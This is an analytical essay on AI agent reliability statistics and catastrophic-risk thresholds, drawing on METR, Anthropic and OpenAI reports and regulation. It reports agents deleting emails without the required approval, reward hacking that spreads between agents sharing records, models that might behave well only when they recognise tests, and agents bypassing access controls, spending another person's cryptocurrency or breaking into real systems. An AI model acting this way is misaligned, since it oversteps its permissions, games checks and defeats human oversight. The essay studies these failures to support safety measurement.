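Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this kind of curve can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. Each task in METR's data has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one task from start to finish. If some tasks are harder than others, the curve can suggest a falling hazard even when every task has a constant one, just as a mixed batch of components does. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, the shape parameter was 0.53, where any value below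 1 indicates a falling hazard.

Even a hazard that rises during every task can produce the same curve. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k},$$

where $Z$ is the difficulty of the task, $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ is the shape of the hazard within the task. METR fits a curve of the form $S(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Zhao proves that for every $k$ of at least $\beta$, some spread of difficulties produces exactly this curve. If $\beta$ is 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could be falling ($k=0.8$), constant ($k=1$) or rising steeply ($k=2$).

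Running each task twice provides the missing information. If an agent fails mainly because some tasks are too hard for it, both runs will usually end the same way. Two independent runs both succeed with probability $p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}$, which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

$$P(\text{both succeed at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

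For tasks at the 50% horizon with $\beta = 0.8$, both runs succeed 33% of the time if $k = 0.8$, 36% if $k = 1$ and 43% if $k = 2$.

When Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs, the results pointed towards rising hazards for the strongest models. This held for all five in the older of two datasets, and for three of the five models with runs from separate batches in the newer one. The finding is fragile, because none of the newer dataset's ten strongest models showed clear evidence of a rise when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

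It also depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments, with the main analyses fixed in advance. The model had to work through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous answer. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

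The gap was between 9 and 16 percentage points in all three experiments on Qwen3-8B. It was 31.5 points on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the gap on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). They accounted for about half of the gap on gpt-oss-20b.

The prefix assumption failed, at least for two small models on artificial sums. An agent that does badly on long tasks may be making more mistakes as it goes, or the long task may have been harder from the first step. Success at the end of a task usually can't distinguish the two, but checking the work at a fixed point along the way can. The experiments also suggest that restarting partway through can reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its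 error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. This only works if someone can verify the intermediate answer.

### How long a task can be at 99.9% success

To predict success on a new task, an operator needs to know the curve's shape but not the reason for it. At high success rates, that shape is a guess. The table gives the longest task that an agent with a 27-hour horizon could complete at each success rate. The last column uses METR's type of curve with $\beta = 1$, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

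| Required success | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds | 1.6 minutes |

All three curves give the same horizon at 50% success, and at 80% their horizons differ by about a factor of two. At 99.9%, the Weibull horizon is about 80 times shorter than the constant-hazard one. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20 in Hamilton's analysis. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

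The bottom rows extrapolate far beyond the data. The January test suite in METR (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more. A few hundred tasks are too few to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 at any task length. The shape parameter of 0.6 also comes from earlier models and easier tasks than the 27-hour horizon does.

Testing agents on very short tasks could settle part of the question. On one-minute tasks, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail about 0.04% of the time under a constant hazard and 0.8% under the Weibull curve. In 1,000 different one-minute tasks, it would probably have no failures under the constant hazard and about eight under the Weibull curve. The scoring would have to be very accurate, since marking one correct answer in 200 as wrong would add five false failures.

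The 50% horizon is uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in the human times may have inflated the best models' horizons and that a cut of about 30% may be justified, but it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' growth rate is better established than their length, since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

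Agents may perform much worse at work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was 33 times as long on METR's scale as in OpenAI's figures, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

### Different kinds of work

The kind of task can matter more than its length. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the standard setup, average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. The average share of the work completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some documents that take a person 45 minutes to process require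 only a few actions from an agent.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant chance of failure per step would predict, but they assume how many more steps longer tasks take. When task length is measured in human time, their results show reliability falling more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. Tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group are at least six times as long as any in the shortest group, so under Ord's model the success rate on them should be no higher than the sixth power of the rate on the shortest tasks. For DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, that limit is 64%, but its actual success rate was 85%. All ten models exceeded their limits. By Zhao's argument, this doesn't show that the hazard falls within a task.

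Some of the extra failures on long tasks came at the beginning. DeepSeek V3 stopped before completing the first part of the task in 2% of runs on the shortest tasks and 11% on the longest. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% to 25%. This is consistent with long tasks being harder from the start, although the first part of a long task may also involve more work. Giving agents a notepad for important facts didn't improve any model's results on long tasks.

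### Failing a task and breaking a rule

Most failures in these studies are harmless, because the agent gives a wrong answer or gives up. Failures are dangerous when an agent does something it was told not to do, which can happen even when it completes its task perfectly.

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied rules that agents overlook after a long conversation. In their example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After many harmless exchanges, the user asks it to carry on with the inbox, and it starts deleting emails without asking. The researchers tested seven models on 103 scenarios, five times each. When the conversation was long and the user didn't repeat the rule, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. When the user repeated the rule or the conversation was short, the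 figure was 1%.

Task success is a poor guide to this kind of safety. When the conversation was short and the rule was restated, the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed only 30% of its tasks safely, but none by breaking the rule. GPT-5.5 completed 89% safely and 1% by breaking the rule. These figures exclude runs in which an agent broke the rule and failed the task, so the total violation rate may be higher.

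Shen and colleagues also prove a more general version of the result that a fixed chance of failure per step makes eventual failure certain. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be a lower bound on the chance that an agent breaks a rule at its $k$th opportunity, given that it hasn't done so before. If the $\varepsilon_k$ sum to infinity, the agent will eventually break the rule with probability one, even if the opportunities are not independent.

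The experiments don't establish such a lower bound. The 12.4% is an average over scenarios, and an agent might break some rules nearly every time and others almost never. A user can also lower the hazard by repeating the rule. Shen and colleagues built a system that repeats the rule automatically and checks each action before the agent carries it out. With it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. If the runs were independent, the $3/t$ rule would put the rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. If the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the limit would be about 3%.

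An upper bound on the risk would be more useful to an operator. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, derive one for chatbots under attack by a user who wants harmful answers. They represent a conversation as a point in space and measure its distance from the unsafe region. Suppose that from every safe point, whatever the attacker does, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that the next turn is safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of that distance. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the slope of METR's curve.) Then

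$$P(\text{safe for } k \text{ turns}) \ge \beta^k \ge 1 - k(1-\beta).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.98, the guarantee is 90% for five turns, 67% for 20 and 13% for 100.

The assumption is demanding because it has to hold even right next to the unsafe region, where a small change can take up all the remaining distance. Liu and colleagues give conditions that would guarantee the assumption, but only for conversations at least a certain distance from the unsafe region. Each turn may reduce that distance, so the conditions may no longer apply after a few turns. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that these conditions give a $\beta$ of zero in many practical settings.

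In their experiments, they instead estimated $\beta$ by sampling, with 100 samples for each group of similar conversations. Even 100 independent samples without a failure would show only that $\beta$ is at least about 0.97, with 95% confidence. Sampling also measures how the model responds to the attacks that the testers tried, while the theorem needs a value for the worst possible attack. The certificate covers only small edits to a known text, such as changing five characters, so it does not cover an attacker who gradually persuades the model. When Liu and colleagues tried such attacks, the models still stayed safe more often than the bound required.

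### Many copies of one agent

Copies of an agent run the same model and tend to fail on the same tasks, so their failures are not independent. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases, METR's repeated runs of a model on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks in a single attempt and 25% in every one of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%.

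This limits the benefit of running extra copies of an agent, because a majority vote doesn't help on tasks that most of the copies fail. The same is true of programs written by separate teams.

Agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted into the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Testing agents one at a time can therefore greatly underestimate how often they will cheat when they share work.

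Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Starting afresh worked better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had begun with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

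Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On one of the two problems, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and didn't cheat. All the tasks were programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start by itself.

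A million copies of an agent running continuously would take about four months to accumulate the three billion hours of testing that the aviation limit requires. But those hours are much weaker evidence if the copies share faults or imitate one another, and the developer may replace the model before the four months are over.

Users also change, and a failure rate measured in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to how often a model will fail under attack. Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, and once one of them publishes a method, others can use it against every copy of the model. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that nearly always succeeds within ten turns, and human testers who defeated deployed defences more than 70% of the time.

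A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. In Vaid's experiments, a model that seldom cheated when working alone cheated almost every time in a team, so a test of single agents would have missed the problem. If a model could recognise tests and behaved well only in them, it would pass every one, and its record would be no evidence about its behaviour in use.

### Incidents without a denominator

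OpenAI has started to publish cases in which its agents acted without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 such cases by 16 October 2026. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment.

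The 19 cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The number of published cases depends on three things:

$$\text{published cases} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{share found and published}.$$

The article does not give the number of runs that produced the 19 cases. The rate would be at least one in 53,000 if there were a million runs, and at least one in 53 million if there were a billion. If OpenAI found and published only a tenth of the cases, the true rate would be ten times the rate calculated from those 19.

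The share of incidents that OpenAI finds and publishes has also changed. Six of the cases were the first published under a new disclosure policy, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which could raise the number of cases it finds even if its agents are behaving better.

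Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Counts for recent months will therefore look low at first, whatever the true rate. The agent that used the wallet belonged to a model family that was no longer OpenAI's flagship by the time of the October article. To turn such cases into a rate, OpenAI would have to publish the number of runs for each model and type of use, how many it monitored, and how often its monitors catch incidents planted by testers.

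## Acceptable rates for catastrophic AI failures

Companies and governments have to decide how high a failure rate they will accept, above all for failures that could kill huge numbers of people or leave humans unable to control AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. It states how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Regulators in other industries have set many of them:

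| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic failure condition on an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Casualties from a US rocket launch | 1 in 10,000 per launch |
| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Structural failure of a US highway bridge | About 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |
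| An accident that kills 1,000 people | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry |

The best-known proposal for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In December 2025 testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he argued that the risk of extinction should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He put the level that humanity would accept at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

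A limit of one in 100 million per year on the risk of human extinction is strict for any one person but lenient in expected deaths. It is 100 times lower than the one-in-a-million yearly risk of death that many regulators allow for an individual. But with eight billion people alive, it allows an average of 80 deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people allows 0.001. Part of the gap arises because accident limits usually apply to a single site or activity, and a country may have thousands of these. Counting the people who would have lived later would make the extinction limit look even more lenient.

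### Per copy, per release or per world

Russell compares his limit with company leaders' estimates of the risk. Interviewed in Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he calls AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The article gives three company leaders' estimates of catastrophic harm, ranging from 10% to 25%, but doesn't state the period they cover. Russell's factor matches a 10% risk spread evenly over a century, or about 0.1% per year, if the acceptable level is between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. If the same risk were spread over ten years, the factor would be one million to ten million. Koch, in *Germansplaining*, reports a talk in which Russell gave a factor of ten million, using one in 100 million as the limit. That factor is correct only if the whole 10% risk falls within one year.

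In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses airline accidents to suggest a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He assumes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. The yearly risk this bound allows depends on what counts as a flight for AI. If it is the release of a new model, and companies release 20 a year, the bound allows a yearly risk of two in a million, which is 200 times Russell's limit. If it is one hour of operation by one copy, the bound allows almost 900 catastrophes a year from a million copies running continuously.

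The aviation limit has the same problem, because at $10^{-9}$ per copy-hour a million copies would cause about nine catastrophes in their 8.76 billion hours a year. Working backwards from Russell's limit for the whole world gives

$$\frac{10^{-8}\text{ per year}}{8.76\times10^{9}\text{ copy-hours per year}} \approx 10^{-18}\text{ per copy-hour}.$$

This division makes sense if each copy can cause a catastrophe alone and the copies fail independently. For causes that all copies share, it gives the wrong answer. Let $N$ copies each run for $h$ hours a year, let $\lambda$ be the rate at which a single copy causes a catastrophe by itself, and let $\mu$ be the yearly rate of catastrophes from shared causes, such as a flaw in a model update. The total yearly rate is

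$$R = Nh\lambda + \mu.$$

If $\mu$ is one in a million, reducing $\lambda$ to $10^{-18}$ still leaves a risk 100 times Russell's limit. An operator who divided $\mu$ by copy-hours could halve the reported rate by running twice as many copies, without making the world any safer.

Assuming independence can cause a far larger error if a catastrophe requires many copies to act together. Suppose it requires at least 100 of the million copies to misbehave in the same hour, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving in a given hour. If the copies are independent, the chance of this happening in a given hour is below $10^{-158}$. But a bad update could make all of them misbehave on the day it arrives.

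Shared causes also reduce the value of a clean record. If a million copies run for a year without causing a catastrophe, their record can support a $\lambda$ within the aviation limit. For the world as a whole, however, that record is one year of evidence, and it rules out only rates above three catastrophes a year. Supporting Russell's limit with a clean record would take 300 million years, however many copies run.

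Risk from shared causes is better measured per decision that introduces them. Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If companies together make 100 such decisions a year, a world limit of $10^{-8}$ allows $10^{-10}$ for each decision. The companies must also share that limit, because if five companies each claimed the full $10^{-8}$, the total would be five times the limit. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each company counts its competitors' expected systems as part of the background risk, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

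### Capability thresholds as a substitute

AI companies have mostly avoided this arithmetic by using capability thresholds. Under these, a company adds safety measures once a model can do something specific, such as give a novice useful instructions for making a biological weapon. It is easier to test for such an ability than to estimate how many deaths it would cause. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, but that current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

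A risk model maps the paths from an AI model's ability to a harm, so it can be used to turn a limit on the harm into a requirement for safeguards. For example, a government might accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Experts might estimate that two groups attempt such an attack each year, and that a model that answered their questions freely would raise each group's chance of success by two percentage points. The total rise would be about four points, or 40 times the limit, so a company could release the model only if its safeguards prevented at least 97.5% of the added risk. If ten groups made the attempt, the safeguards would have to prevent 99.5%. The requirement therefore depends on the number of terrorist groups, which intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate than an AI company.

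The limit in this example applies to the increase in risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend when the danger already exists without AI. They would state the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The range of scenarios a limit covers also matters. US rocket regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch dangers, and later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined.

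Capability thresholds can also be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post with the same title as the company's document, notes that the company's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated and could no longer measure improvement.

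### Arguments for and against a number

One argument for risk thresholds is that they make different dangers comparable. A company that measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Separate capability thresholds might allow far more risk from one danger than from another without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would provide this benefit even without a threshold.

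Setting the limit before a model is built adds accountability, because a company that has already built one has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, and in an interview with NDTV, Russell urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". He would also make developers prove that they meet the limit before they deploy a system, which would give them a reason to collect evidence. Price similarly concludes that those who want to set aside a catastrophic risk should have to make the stronger case, because wrongly dismissing such a risk does much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

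The main objection is that nobody has the data, because there are few past incidents, the worst outcomes have never happened, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies can collect data on near misses and smaller harms, and that until estimates improve, a threshold should inform decisions without determining them. For instance, exceeding it could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

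Without data, estimates depend on people's judgement, which depends partly on their position. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100 launches. The shuttles' 24 earlier flights couldn't show who was right, since even with a failure rate of 10% there was an 8% chance of no losses. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, close to the engineers' estimate. At AI companies, the evidence can also consist largely of staff opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of Anthropic's earlier conclusions rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

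A precise number can also hide doubt about the argument behind it. Even a small chance of a mistake in the argument can outweigh the calculated risk, as with a simulator that might leave out a danger. If a mistake would mean a true yearly risk of one in 1,000, a company can claim a risk of one in 100 million ($10^{-8}$) only if the chance of such a mistake is well below one in 100,000. This is a strong objection to treating $10^{-8}$ as a measurement, but a weaker one to using it as a limit, because it shows how confident a company must be before claiming to meet the limit.

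Thresholds may also encourage companies to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest outside assessors, checks by regulators, and dividing a scenario into steps that different people estimate. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Dividing the work makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a convenient total, but it can compound a shared bias. If each of the five assessors estimates half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

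Another objection is that regulators would have to specify which harms count, even though a general-purpose model has countless effects, many of which its developer can't foresee or prevent. Regulators would also have to weigh deaths against benefits such as scientific discoveries, and decide how much to value future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

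### Frameworks and laws in 2026

In 2024, 16 companies promised at a Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies based on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

Anthropic now publishes assessments of overall risk, but it states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models (with aims their developers did not intend) would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report raised its rating for this type of risk from "very low" to "low". Without a scale, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk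 has doubled or grown a hundredfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a critic's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The EU's AI Act requires measures against systemic risks to be proportionate to the risks' severity and probability, but sets no acceptable probability. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies define risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. The code sets no acceptable probability either, and leaves companies to explain why they consider a risk acceptable.

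*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, describes three major proposals before the US Congress in December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None of these provisions sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so an official who can block a model would still have to decide how much risk justifies blocking it.

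### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues for low risk without giving a failure rate. Among its main claims are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but remains undetected is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining dangers. Four arguments support the second claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Each argument supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

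The combined strength of the four arguments depends on whether they are independent. If each one cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of five and they shared no weaknesses, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. If all four relied on models not recognising tests, the combined factor might be little more than five. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

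Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

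These two judgements are compatible, because a model that can't do much damage poses little risk even if nobody knows its aims. But this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable, so the verdict on one model doesn't automatically apply to the next. A record of safe use adds only modest support. In an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) took some reassurance from weeks of public use without major incidents. But by the $3/t$ rule, eight weeks without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 20 a year.

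### From a verdict to a bound

Smaller incidents offer more data, but the rate depends heavily on which runs are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

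| Runs searched | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| A wide range of tests, training runs and logs | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. They cover somewhat different kinds of incident, but most of the difference comes from how often the models had an opportunity to do harm. The rate of one in 120 million would be badly misleading for a model with internet access and a hacking task.

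The rates also depend on what the search missed. Anthropic's wide search found all four known cases again and no others as serious. If the known cases are typical, finding all four shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such cases. Anthropic could learn more by planting realistic incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

With such data, METR's verdict could become a bound. Suppose Anthropic defined a serious incident in advance, monitored all ten million runs of one model in a year, and found none. Suppose its monitors also caught all of 40 planted incidents, and its safeguards contained all of 4,000 realistic simulated ones. For 98% confidence in each step, replace the 3 in the $3/t$ rule with 3.9. The monitors then catch at least 90% of incidents, the true number is at most about 4.3 a year, and at most about one incident in 1,000 escapes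 containment. If every escape led to a catastrophe, the yearly rate would be at most

$$4.3 \times \frac{3.9}{4{,}000} \approx 0.004.$$

All three steps hold jointly with at least 94% confidence. The resulting bound of about 0.4% a year would be much clearer than "low", but it is still about 400,000 times Russell's limit. Reaching that limit would take about 1.7 billion simulated incidents without an escape. If the model's use grew tenfold the following year, the bound would also rise tenfold.

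The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in simulations as in real use, and that the simulations include every important way an incident could escalate. METR's doubts about alignment and monitoring apply to both assumptions. Anthropic would also have to repeat the simulations for each more capable model.

Outsiders could check such a bound only if Anthropic published the counts behind it. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk from a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Counts of runs, planted incidents and failed containments would reveal much less about how to build a model.
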